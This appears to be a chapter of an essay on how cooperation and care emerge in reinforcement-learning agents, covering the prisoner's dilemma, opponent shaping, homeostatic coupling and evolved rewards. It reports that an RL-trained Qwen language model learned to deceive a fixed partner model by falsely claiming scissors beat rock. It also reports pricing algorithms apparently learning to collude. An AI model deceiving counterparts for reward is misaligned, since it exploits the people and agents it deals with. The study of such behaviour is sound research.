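In a game like Cleanup, an agent may fail to help because helping doesn't increase its reward or because it never learned how. The prisoner's dilemma rules out the second explanation, since neither cooperating nor defecting takes skill. Players can't attack each other or feed a hungry partner, so experiments with the game compare defection with cooperation rather than attack with care. But they show when an agent that maximizes only its own reward will give up a point to benefit someone else.

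### A partner who doesn't respond

A player's points in each round depend on both moves:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the partner does, a player who cooperates instead of defecting loses 1 point and gives the partner 3.

Suppose the partner cooperates with a fixed probability p, regardless of what the player does. The player's average points are then

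cooperating: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

defecting: 4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 3p + 1

Defecting earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the partner's probability p of cooperating. An independent learner in effect treats p as fixed and learns that defecting earns more, so it defects more often. Its partner is learning the same thing, so p falls for both of them. If both start by choosing at random, each averages 2 points a round at first, but only 1 once both always defect.

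*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes mutual defection to agents adapting independently of each other. The simplest learners, which don't even remember the previous round, can sometimes cooperate for a while. Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues (2017) identified payoffs and learning settings that help them do so, but concluded that one chance defection could undo the cooperation. Two such learners may keep cooperating because each associates defecting with the 1 point it got when both defected. If one of them then defects by chance, it gets 4 points and begins to raise its estimate of what defecting earns.

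### A partner who does

Now suppose the partner cooperates until the player defects once, and then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. With a discount factor of γ, a player who always cooperates collects

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ)

and one who always defects collects

4 + γ + γ² + … = 4 + γ / (1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting once γ reaches 1/3. The points are the same as before, and the only change is that the partner's later moves depend on the player's own.

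Tit-for-tat, a milder partner, can have the same effect. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperating gains 1 point now and loses 3 in the next round, so the threshold is again 1/3. Patience favors cooperation here because the loss from defecting comes later, whereas it favored shooting in Gathering because the benefit of shooting comes later.

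The threshold at which cooperating earns more applies only if the partner already punishes defection. At the start of learning, the partner instead moves more or less at random, so the first calculation applies and defecting earns more. By the time either agent could learn to respond to the other, both may have stopped cooperating. Neither then gains by cooperating alone, because cooperating with a constant defector earns 0 instead of 1.

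Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, provide some evidence that learners can be patient enough to sustain cooperation and still defect. They trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners on each of 12 versions of the game, for up to a billion rounds, and compared them with people who had played the same versions in laboratories. In one version, the payoffs were 40 for mutual cooperation, 25 for mutual defection, 50 for exploiting the partner and 12 for being exploited. The discount factor was 0.75, above the 0.4 threshold for cooperating with a grim-trigger partner. People cooperated about 60 percent of the time in that version, compared with 0.35 percent for the Q-learners.

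People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all 12 versions, significantly so in eight. When Kasberger and colleagues made the algorithms explore far more during training, the algorithms overtook people by 2 to 4 percentage points in two of the versions most favorable to cooperation, but fell further behind in several others. Even so, people and Q-learners respond to similar conditions, and *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) reports correlations above 0.8 between their cooperation rates. The likeliest reason for the gap, which Kasberger and colleagues suggest, is that people have been learning to cooperate all their lives, while the algorithms start with no experience.

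### Slow learners and far-sighted learners

If early training pushes agents toward defection, much should depend on how strongly they react to a few bad rounds. The learning rate α controls this. After each round, a Q-learner replaces its old estimate with

(1 − α) × old estimate + α × new evidence

At a learning rate of 0.1, each round moves the agent's estimate a tenth of the way toward the new evidence, while at 0.9 it moves the estimate nine-tenths of the way and overwrites almost everything the agent had learned.

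Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, varied the learning rate and the discount factor for two Q-learners that could see both players' previous moves. Mutual cooperation paid 1, mutual defection 0, exploiting 1.2 and being exploited −0.2, a weaker temptation than in the table above. They ran each combination 50 times and measured cooperation only after millions of rounds. The results fall into three regions:

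- Agents with a low learning rate and a high discount factor cooperated most of the time.
- Agents with a low learning rate but little regard for the future kept up some cooperation.
- Agents that were both forgetful and short-sighted always defected.

Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report that players generally cooperate when they value past experience and take a long-term view. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) found the same two effects in a model where agents also respond to each other's reputations.

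The cooperating pairs behaved much like players of win-stay, lose-shift, who keep their move after a good round and change it after a bad one. Such a player cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. With the points in the table, a player who defects once against this strategy gains 1 point, then loses 2 in a round of mutual defection, after which both return to cooperating. The threshold is therefore 1/2, higher than for tit-for-tat, because the punishment is milder.

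Ding and colleagues also observed that agents became tolerant of their partner's defections before cooperation collapsed, and they suggest that this tolerance may be an early sign of a crisis. This fits the first calculation, since a partner that cooperates however it is treated has a fixed p, and an agent facing a fixed p does better by defecting.

Some of Kasberger and colleagues' pairs of Q-learners learned the less sensible strategy of cooperating only after a round in which both had defected. Two agents that follow this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time.

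### Language models that became greedy

These learners begin without any habits, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about fairness and trust, and its developers usually train it further to be agreeable. It might therefore be less likely to learn to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this in three ten-round games with small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

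The first game was the prisoner's dilemma, with 5 points for exploiting the partner instead of 4. The prompts never named the game and called the moves A and B, so that the models could not simply draw on descriptions of it in their training data. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divided hats, books and balls that each might value differently. In the third, Trust-and-Split, two players divided ten coins. Each player privately received rock, paper or scissors, and each coin was worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sent one message, and then both proposed how many coins to keep. If the proposals added up to more than ten, the players shared the coins in proportion to what they had proposed.

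In the coin game, two players divide ten coins, each worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, which gives one player 50 points and the other 5, an average of 27.5. If they give all ten coins to the player who values them more, that player gets 100 points and the other gets none, an average of 50. Each player is the one who values the coins more equally often, so over many rounds both would score higher by giving the coins to that player than by always claiming everything.

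Piche and colleagues trained each model against itself with a standard method that replays a game several times and compares the results. A move has a positive advantage if it led to more reward than the average of the other replays, and training makes such moves more likely. Each player's advantage counted only that player's reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models first earned more than they would have from mutual defection, but training reduced their earnings to that level. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy play would have given them, then fell to that level too. The Llama and Gemma models started with low earnings in those games and moved directly to greedy play, so they had little cooperation to lose. The models learned to make the highest claim for every item, even items they valued less than their partner did. In the coin game, they reported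 their hands honestly but still claimed all the coins.

Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed and random length. They might have differed in theory, because a fixed number of rounds could lead agents to defect when nobody can punish a defection in the last one.

A Qwen model was trained for its own reward against a fixed partner, GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit its partner, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore have the coins. Nobody had rewarded the deception itself, just as Leibo and colleagues had not rewarded hits in Gathering. Deception increased the Qwen model's reward because the larger model accepted the false claims and never adapted.

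### Learning with the partner's learning in mind

Self-interested agents defect when they treat their partner as fixed, so one remedy is to make them account for how the partner learns, an approach called opponent shaping. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces this approach to LOLA, a 2018 method that gave each agent a model of how its own moves would change its opponent's next update. The LOLA agents surprised their designers by learning tit-for-tat, while ordinary agents in the same game kept defecting. A later method, M-FOS, shaped opponents without an explicit model of them.

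LOLA takes too much computation for a language model, so Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. Standard training strengthens the agent's move at time t in proportion to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …]

A₂(t) is the partner's advantage from the same round, and β sets the strength of the added term. The bracket adds up how well the agent has recently been doing. When the agent has been doing well, training favors moves that benefit the partner, and when it has been doing badly, training favors moves that hurt the partner.

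This example uses β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values that Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma. The other numbers are hypothetical. After one earlier round, a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in the earlier round was +2, the added term is 0.45 × 3 × 1.8 = 2.43. The total is 1.43, so training makes the generous move more likely even though it leaves the agent worse off. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −3.43 and the move becomes much less likely.

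The method assumes that the partner tends to choose moves that bring it more reward. An agent that is generous after good rounds and mean after bad ones gives the partner a reason to make the rounds good. The agent's reward is unchanged, and its partner's points matter to it only to the extent that they affect what the partner does next.

Piche and colleagues tested it on one of the Qwen models, with these average points per player and round:

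| Game | Two greedy players | Two Advantage Alignment players | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.0 | 2.96 | 3 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 109.8 | about 128 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 | 50 |

The first row comes from three runs with different random seeds, and each of the other two comes from eight. With the added term removed and everything else unchanged, every run ended in greedy play. The method isn't reliable even with the term. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight runs settled on greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried another model, Olmo3 7B, on Trust-and-Split, all three runs ended up producing malformed text. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, although the finished model doesn't.

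Rewarding each player for the pair's total worked better when both players were trained this way, with an average of 49.9 in Trust-and-Split. But these players kept giving even to greedy partners, and got 17.5 points a round while the greedy partners got 50.6. Advantage Alignment players got 26.2 against greedy partners, who got 30.0. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent for its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment player, the new agent learned to cooperate, because no other strategy gave it a higher reward.

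Whether this counts as "something extra" depends partly on what is measured. The fifth measure of readiness is what designers add to the reward, and cooperation here needs no such addition. But designers did have to add a term to the learning rule, which they did not have to do for greed.

However, the same added term favors hurting after bad rounds as well as helping after good ones. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) makes this symmetry explicit. Its agent estimates how good a situation is for its partner by evaluating it as if in the partner's place. The cooperative policy adds a weighted version of this estimate to the value of the agent's own moves, and the defecting policy subtracts one. The two formulas are otherwise the same, apart from the choice of weight. The agent starts with the cooperative policy, switches to the defecting one when it detects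 that the partner is defecting, and switches back after a period of punishment.

Altmann and colleagues make the response immediate by changing the rewards instead. Their agents report their rewards to each other and transfer the difference from their neighbor's average. If one agent steadily exploits another, the transfer can swap their points. With the payoffs in the first table, the exploiter would then get 0 and the victim 4.

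### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Opponent shaping can produce cooperation, but its training method explicitly accounts for how the partner learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cooperate with ordinary reinforcement learning by changing only whom the agents played.

Their agents were small recurrent networks, which could base each choice on all the earlier rounds of a game. Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, with 1 point for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting and −1 for being exploited. An agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, without being told which it faced. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four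 possible outcomes of the previous round.

The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two training methods. Weis and colleagues then removed one feature of the training setup at a time. Agents that met only other learners ended up defecting. Agents that played against both learners and fixed strategies also ended up defecting if they received a description of their partner at the start. This description consisted of the strategy's probabilities for a fixed partner and a marker for a learner.

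The second result is more surprising, since knowing one's partner would seem to help. Weis and colleagues explain it as a chain of three steps and tested each step separately.

They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies. Because it faced a different partner in each game, the agent learned to identify the partner's strategy during play and switch to the best response. Its behavior adapted within a game much as if it were learning, although its network weights did not change.

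An agent that adapts can be exploited. Weis and colleagues froze the first agent and trained a second one against it, and the second learned extortion. An extortioner makes cooperating more profitable for its victim than defecting, while keeping the larger share. With the payoffs in the first table, it could defect in one round out of three as long as its victim always cooperated, and in every round if the victim stopped. A victim that always cooperates averages 2 points and the extortioner 3.33. Mutual defection would give the victim only 1 point, so an agent that looks for the best reply cooperates.

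Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each still adapted within a game, so both gave in to the other's pressure and cooperated more. Training then reinforced this change from game to game. In the made-up example, two players average 2.33 points if they each defect in one round out of three, and 3 points if they always cooperate.

This explains why both conditions matter. An agent that meets only one kind of partner, or knows from the start whom it is facing, has no reason to learn to adapt during the game. Its partner then gains nothing by pressuring it, so the process that leads to cooperation never starts.

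The last step is less certain than the other two. With the more standard training method, pairs of extortioners at first moved toward cooperation, but with some random seeds they later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues also tested only one game and very small networks.

They nevertheless expect the approach to suit large language models, which already adapt during a conversation and have learned from text by many kinds of people. Piche and colleagues' models had both advantages and still became greedy. Most likely, the variety has to be present during reinforcement learning, when those models played only against themselves. Adding earlier versions of the same model as partners didn't prevent greed either. Earlier versions may be too similar to each other, but neither experiment tested this.

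### When an accident starts a feud

Cooperation that relies on retaliation is fragile because players may retaliate against a mistake. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round, the other copies the defection while the first copies its partner's cooperation. They then take turns exploiting each other, averaging 2 points instead of 3, until another accident changes the pattern. In the long run they cooperate only half the time, however rare accidents are. A grim-trigger player responds to a single mistake by defecting in every later round. Two win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, which may partly explain why Q-learners often settle on that strategy.

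A cleverer agent might consider whether a partner's defection was intended. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built such agents for a version of the game in which chance reverses each intended move with a known probability. The agents use a partner's past moves to estimate the probability that a given defection was accidental, and they learn how the partner tends to react. Mahadew and Shock compared them with agents that treat every move as intended.

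Without accidents, pairs of agents that inferred intentions and pairs of simpler agents both cooperated almost perfectly. When 5 percent of moves went wrong, the agents that inferred intentions cooperated more than the simpler ones. But between 10 and 15 percent, their cooperation rate collapsed to 0.25, and they scored lower than the simpler agents, whose cooperation declined gradually.

At 15 percent noise, partners really were hostile more often. An accident sometimes led an agent to retaliate, and its partner correctly identified the retaliation as deliberate and retaliated in turn. The agents were still as good at recognizing accidents, since a partner with good intentions would produce a forgivable number of defections in 97 percent of five-round stretches, and a hostile partner in only 3 percent. But their experience implied that a cooperative partner had only about a 25 percent chance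 of remaining cooperative for five rounds, down from 61 percent at 10 percent noise, so it made sense to expect hostility.

No such feud occurred when the agents played a fixed tit-for-tat strategy, even at higher noise levels. A feud requires two players who keep revising their opinions of each other. The result shows how chance errors and accurate reasoning alone can produce hostility between agents that started with no inclination to it. But the hostility consists of withholding cooperation, since players in this game cannot attack each other.

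Agents that infer intentions could also take advantage of a forgiving partner. With any noise, both kinds of agent learned to defect constantly against a partner playing win-stay, lose-shift. The partner returned to cooperation every second round, so the agents alternated between earning 5 points for exploiting it and 1 for mutual defection, an average of 3, which is the same as for mutual cooperation.

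### Is cooperation under threat a form of care?

Lasting mutual cooperation counts as mutual benefit in Hamilton's table, but it isn't care-like. Care-like behavior must also be directed at another agent's need, and players in the prisoner's dilemma have no needs. A point is worth the same to a player with 300 points as to one with none, so agents can't learn to respond to differences in need.

Cooperation between learners need not benefit anyone else. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) cites a study of German gas stations that adopted pricing software after 2017. Their profit margins rose only where competing stations also used such software. This is what we would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other, a form of cooperation that benefits sellers at drivers' expense.

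We can test for something closer to care by looking at how agents treat a partner who never retaliates. During training, Weis and colleagues' agents defected heavily against fixed strategies that did not behave like tit-for-tat. The Advantage Alignment players were gentler, though they still clearly exploited their partner. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 points a round with a partner who always cooperated, while the partner earned 102.7. A consistently greedy player left the same partner with only 68.3. The Advantage Alignment players may have learned this restraint by playing against partners who retaliated. If so, further training with partners who always cooperate should gradually remove it, as the first calculation predicts for any partner whose behavior is fixed.

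These experiments give the dependence view some support. Agents that can affect each other's future come to benefit each other, even when their reward includes no concern for others. But each agent depends on the other's restraint, and secures it by being able to punish. Weis and colleagues' agents learned to extort before they learned to cooperate. That order doesn't show that harm is generally easier to learn, because extortion was a stage on the way to cooperation and the experiment included no act of care that the agents could have learned first.

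The imaginary button in Gathering shows most clearly how this cooperation differs from care. Pressing it takes one apple from the agent and gives three to a partner too weak to forage. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma involves the same loss for the agent and the same gain for the partner. In the repeated game, an agent will accept that loss if it values the next round at least a third as much as this one, because a partner who can respond will return the favor. The weak partner can neither give apples back nor punish, so even a perfectly patient agent, rewarded only for its own apples, has no reason to press the button.

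## What has to be added before agents feed or rescue each other

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated an agent whose partner could neither repay nor punish it, and looked for a design change that would lead the agent to share its food. Other researchers have tried different additions, including a form of guilt, evolution over many generations and a ban on harmful actions.

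### A partner that can never repay

Yoshida and Man based their first simulated world on experiments by de Waal, in which brown capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. The world has two agents, each with high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low, and it then stays low until it eats. One agent, the feeder, controls the food. If the feeder eats, its own energy will be high at the next step. If it passes the food, the partner's energy will be high at the next step, and the feeder still has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low if its energy is high. The partner has no actions, so it cannot repay the feeder, and neither agent can attack the other.

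The feeder's reward depends on homeostasis, which means keeping bodily states within livable limits. The drive, D, measures how far the agent's energy is from where it should be. The agent gains reward when D falls and loses it when D rises. Yoshida and Man set D to the negative logarithm of each state's desirability, which was 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. D is therefore about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, a difference of 2.94.

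In some runs they also made the partner's need part of the feeder's own:

D = D_self + w × D_partner

In homeostatic coupling, the partner's need counts alongside the feeder's own. Its weight, w, was set to 0.5, so the partner's need counted half as much as the feeder's. The feeder was trained 20 times in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Can the feeder observe the partner's energy? | Does the partner's energy affect the feeder's drive? | What the feeder learned |
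|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | It rarely passed food |
| Seeing the need | Yes | No | It rarely passed food |
| Sharing the need | No | Yes | It passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Both | Yes | Yes | It passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low |

Seeing the partner's need made no difference by itself, because nothing in the feeder's reward depended on it.

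An episode ends once either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row, but this gives a selfish feeder no reason to keep its partner's energy up. A feeder that always eats stays at high energy, so its drive doesn't change and it earns no reward from one step to the next. It therefore loses nothing when the episode ends.

### How much concern is enough?

A rough calculation shows how much coupling the feeder needs. Suppose its own energy is high and its partner's is low. If it passes the food instead of eating, its expected drive at the next step rises by 0.1 × 2.94, or about 0.29, because of the 10 percent risk. The partner's drive falls by 2.94, which counts for w × 2.94. Passing the food is therefore better when

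w × 2.94 > 0.1 × 2.94

that is, when w is greater than 0.1. The calculation looks only one step ahead, but it suggests that a w of 0.5 was about five times what the feeder needed.

By the same arithmetic, a coupled feeder with a w of 0.5 should pass the food only when its own energy is high and its partner's is low. If its own energy is low, passing the food leaves it low for certain, so passing is worthwhile only if w exceeds 1. If both agents have high energy, each runs the same 10 percent risk, so w would again have to exceed 1.

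A feeder that shares the partner's need but cannot see it has to guess whether the partner is low. With a w of 0.5, it should pass the food once the chance of that exceeds about 11 percent. The chance reaches that level after only two steps without food, which probably explains why these feeders passed food so often.

The experiment has no harmful action, but suppose it had a third action that dropped the partner from high energy to low and made the feeder miss its meal. A feeder with a w of 0 would never use it, because it carries a 10 percent risk and brings no benefit. The feeder would need a w below about −0.11, meaning that it gained from its partner's need. When a harmful act and a helpful act both require a sacrifice and match this closely, they are about equally far from self-interest.

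### Delivering food and rescuing a partner

In Yoshida and Man's second world, helping takes several actions. Five squares lie in a row, with food at the right end and the partner trapped at the left. The feeder has to pick up food, carry it to the partner and pass it. Energy is now a number that falls by 0.003 a step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The ideal level is 0, and the episode ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1.

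They also made the partner's need harder to observe. A fixed network, identical in both agents, turned each agent's energy into an outward expression made up of five numbers. The feeder learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression. When the feeder only saw the partner's expression, the pair survived for 356 steps on average. When the need it inferred counted in its drive instead, they survived for 2,147 steps, and with both they survived for 2,625. The margins of error of the last two figures overlap, so seeing the expression as well may not have helped.

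A partner that started at 0 and never ate would last 333 steps, so 356 steps is about what we would expect without help. The feeder let its partner starve even though it had plenty of time to feed it. A delivery and the walk back take about ten steps, the feeder's own meal takes two, and each agent needs a meal only about every 33 steps. Eating more in the spare time wouldn't benefit the feeder, because its drive also rises when it has too much energy.

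It is hard to explain why coupled pairs still survived for 1,628 steps, or 1,125 if the feeder also saw the expression, when Yoshida and Man left the part of the network that reads expressions untrained, making its estimates of the partner's need essentially random. They didn't find this in the first world and suggest that it may be related to energy being a continuous number. In some runs, the random estimate may have risen by chance as the partner got hungrier. Lifespans varied widely between runs, which fits this explanation.

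The third world is an open field in which both agents can move, gather food, eat and pass food to each other. At each step, each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7 and leaves it unable to move. It then dies after about 300 steps unless its partner brings it food. In one run, a coupled agent fetched food for its immobile partner, which could then move again.

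Here the partner can repay a rescue, so the dependence view predicts that even agents without coupling should rescue each other. They didn't, and their episodes stayed short. This counts against the dependence view, but less strongly than it seems to, because the discount factor was 0.99 and an agent's next accident is on average 2,000 steps away. Averaged over the times it might happen, that accident counts for only about a twentieth as much as an immediate one. Saving a partner also wouldn't benefit an agent unless the partner had already learned to return the favor. The result might be different with a higher discount factor or more frequent accidents.

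Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, had already found the same pattern in simpler versions of these worlds, where agents had direct access to each other's energy. They concluded that agents will not help each other without some motivation beyond their own homeostasis.

### One button that gives and one that takes

None of these worlds lets an agent do harm. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, ran a small experiment that included both harm and help. Two agents collected apples in separate rooms and could affect each other only through a button, which worked differently in three games:

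- In Give, an agent with twice as many apples as the other could add apples to the other's room at no cost to its own supply.
- In Dictate, one agent started with all the apples and could send those it had not yet eaten to the other room.
- In Take, the agent with fewer apples could remove all the remaining apples from the other's room, but got none of them.

Self-interested agents, which cared only about their own apples, didn't press the button in any of the games, so they learned neither to give nor to take. Give and Take are a rare matched pair because pressing the button in either game only takes time and brings the agent no apples.

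Hughes and colleagues then added a dislike of inequality, using a formula that economists had developed to explain why people share money with strangers. An agent's reward becomes

own reward − α × (how far others are ahead) − β × (how far it is ahead of others)

where each gap is an average over the other agents. The α term works somewhat like envy and the β term like guilt. Agents with the guilt term pressed the button in Give, and also in Dictate, where doing so could only reduce their own harvest. Agents with the envy term pressed it in Take. The same formula can therefore produce costly help or pointless harm, depending on which term is switched on.

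Hughes and colleagues got the best group outcomes in two larger games with α at 5 and β at 0.05. They did not look for the smallest values that would make an agent harm or help another, so these results don't show that harm needs a hundred times more added to the reward than help does.

The larger games were Cleanup and Harvest, each with five agents that could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. In Cleanup, guilt led two of the five agents to clean the river regularly, but most of the group had to have the guilt term because agents without it could easily exploit those with it. In Harvest, a single envious agent was enough to preserve the apples by fining agents that picked too many, although the fines used up much of the group's gain. Envy needed fewer agents than guilt did, but it protected the apples by harming others, and the two results come from different games.

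When Hughes and colleagues delayed either the guilt or the envy signal, its benefit disappeared. An agent that strips a patch of apples gains at once, but the loss comes much later. The added terms penalize the agent immediately, so it can learn which action caused the loss.

### Can evolution supply the concern?

Hughes and colleagues chose the guilt and envy weights themselves. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such weights could evolve. Each agent had a small reward network that computed an extra reward for it from every player's recent rewards. The agents learned their policies by reinforcement during play, while the reward networks changed more slowly through mutation and selection.

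When each agent had its own reward network and met others at random, the networks evolved to be selfish. Groups did no better in Cleanup than without reward networks, and only moderately better in Harvest. Evolutionary theory predicts this, because an agent whose network rewards it for other agents' success spends more time cleaning, collects fewer apples and so leaves fewer copies of that network.

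Wang and colleagues found two ways around this. One was to group agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that agents that cleaned played mostly with others that cleaned. The other was to give all five players in a game the same reward network and select networks by the group's total harvest. Both worked about as well as the guilt and envy weights that Hughes and colleagues had chosen by hand. In Cleanup, a shared network that rewarded agents when other players were rewarded was enough. In Harvest, the network's two main weights evolved in opposite directions.

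Madhushani and colleagues later replaced guilt and envy with a single angle that sets how much others' rewards count to an agent. Willis and colleagues instead used the share of its own reward that the agent keeps. Kanagawa and Doya continued with evolved rewards but applied them to prey and predators.

### Parents that feed without any reward

Concern for others can evolve if its benefits go mostly to individuals that also have it. Families are the usual example in nature. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors a costly act if its benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness between the two, exceeds its cost to the actor. A mammal mother and her young have a relatedness of 1/2, so selection favors feeding them only if the benefit to them is more than twice the cost to her.

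Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested whether feeding would evolve in a simulated population of up to 2,500 agents. Each newborn received a copy of its parent's network with small random changes, so the relatedness between parent and offspring was almost 1. For feeding to evolve, it therefore had to help the offspring only slightly more than it harmed the parent. These conditions are more favorable to care than the ones mammals face.

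Every agent loses energy over time and with each action. It dies if its energy runs out and can reproduce if it has enough. It gains 20 units of energy by eating a plant, and it can give the same amount from its own supply to an agent directly in front of it. It can see which agents are infants and which are its own offspring. It gets no reward for feeding others or for anything else, and its network doesn't change during its life. Feeding an infant doesn't help the parent survive or reproduce.

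Taylor-Davies and colleagues made infancy harder in three ways. Infants got less energy from each plant, often failed when they tried to eat, or often failed when they tried to move. The researchers estimated the benefit of feeding by comparing the lifespans of infants that were fed and infants that weren't. In runs where the benefit was greater, agents fed others more and were more likely to choose their own offspring to feed. The estimated benefit accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding, measured on a logarithmic scale.

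The estimate of benefit is uncertain because infants that received food may also have lived in places with more plants, where parents had more to give. But food-rich birthplaces would not explain why agents favored their own offspring. Taylor-Davies and colleagues also accounted for how often parents happened to be facing their offspring.

They then ran the simulations again with newborns placed on random squares instead of next to their parents. This greatly weakened the link between the benefit of feeding and how much agents fed others, more than preventing parents from recognizing their offspring did. If infants are born beside their parents, an agent that feeds the closest infant will mostly feed its own, even if it can't tell them apart. When newborns are scattered, the closest infant is usually another agent's, and a parent is seldom close enough to feed its own.

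Designers therefore don't need to write care into a reward function, because selection can produce it, much as it produced the brain circuits that mice use for parenting. But these agents never learn, so the study doesn't show that care can arise through trial and error within a lifetime. They also can't attack, whereas the agents in Bejjani and colleagues' study could evolve to attack more but not to feed their young more.

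### Helping by giving others more options

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* tests helpers that give another agent, the leader, more choices without knowing its goals. Their reward is the number of different states the leader could reach within a certain number of moves, or an estimate of its choices that takes less computation.

In one grid world, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that kept a door open. The helper learned to do this without knowing that the leader wanted the apple. In another game, the two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. Helpers also learned to protect a leader from pursuers, and did so better than helpers that shared the leader's reward, perhaps because the leader's options change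 at every step, while pursuers catch it only occasionally.

The method can also fail badly. When the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, helpers that looked only a few moves ahead blocked the entrance. A leader can step in four directions in an open space but only forward or back in a corridor, so by this measure blocking the entrance preserved the leader's options, even though it kept the leader from the apple. Helpers that looked further ahead stayed out of the way.

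These helpers had almost no interests of their own to give up, so the experiments don't show how much concern it would take to outweigh self-interest. Later work examines effects on third parties. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) introduces grid worlds for measuring how an assistant that serves one user can reduce a bystander's control over its surroundings.

### Hinton's proposal and a theorem about indifference

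In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped establish modern neural networks, proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts". He reasoned that a mother cares for her baby even though she is far more capable. When he was asked that November whether anyone had begun work on the idea, he answered, "Not really". He returned to it in a lecture in Vienna in October 2026. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) addresses the earlier question of how a network might acquire care. In its simulations, a "mother" network trains a "child" network to care for other people.

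Balogh first proves that a learner rewarded only for its own task will learn the same behavior regardless of which outcomes count as harm, provided that neither its reward nor its inputs contain harm labels. For example, its training would be exactly the same in a world where poisoning a person is harmful and in an otherwise identical world where it is harmless. The proof takes one step, because changing the labels changes nothing the learner calculates. Balogh also reversed every label in a simulation and got an identical result.

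The theorem means only that a learner of this kind will never do something because it helps or hurts someone else. The learner may still cause harm. Agents in Gathering would have learned to shoot their rivals whether or not anyone called it harm.

In Balogh's test world, people ask for water and need it within two steps. The water may be poisoned, in which case the child can replace it. The child can also ignore the request and work on its own task. A child trained without any measure of harm left about 0.35 requests per step unanswered, by a discounted count, although it could see that people were thirsty. Even a perfect helper would have caused harm at a rate of 0.012. The child's indifference led it to neglect people rather than attack them, and it almost never poisoned anyone because it almost never gave anyone water.

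### Training a network to put others first

One simple remedy is to reward help or penalize harm. In Balogh's world, the child earns 3 points of thanks for serving someone. If it loses c points for causing harm, it still scores higher by causing harm once its own task earns more than 3 + c points. A penalty of 10 points therefore stops working when the task earns more than 13, and a penalty of 1,000 when it earns more than 1,003.

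Balogh uses a veto instead. A fixed scale assigns 1 to a harmless outcome, 0.2 to an unmet request and 0 to a poisoning. The child learns to estimate the value of the worst outcome each action could lead to if the child acts as well as possible afterward. It may choose only actions whose estimated value is at least 0.5, or the least harmful ones if none reaches 0.5. From these, it picks the one that is best for itself.

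The estimate has to include an action's later effects. Suppose the water is poisoned and a request will expire in two steps. If the child works on its own task, nobody suffers at that step, but at the next it must either give poisoned water or let the request expire. The veto therefore rules out everything except replacing the water. In an earlier experiment, the child judged actions only by their immediate effects, and in one of five runs it went on causing avoidable harm. This was part of the reason the experiment failed the test Balogh had set in advance.

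With the improved estimate, Balogh trained children in a world with two people, then removed the mother and moved the children to a world with four people. The reward for the child's own task then rose from 2 to 60 points. In all five runs, the children caused only unavoidable harm.

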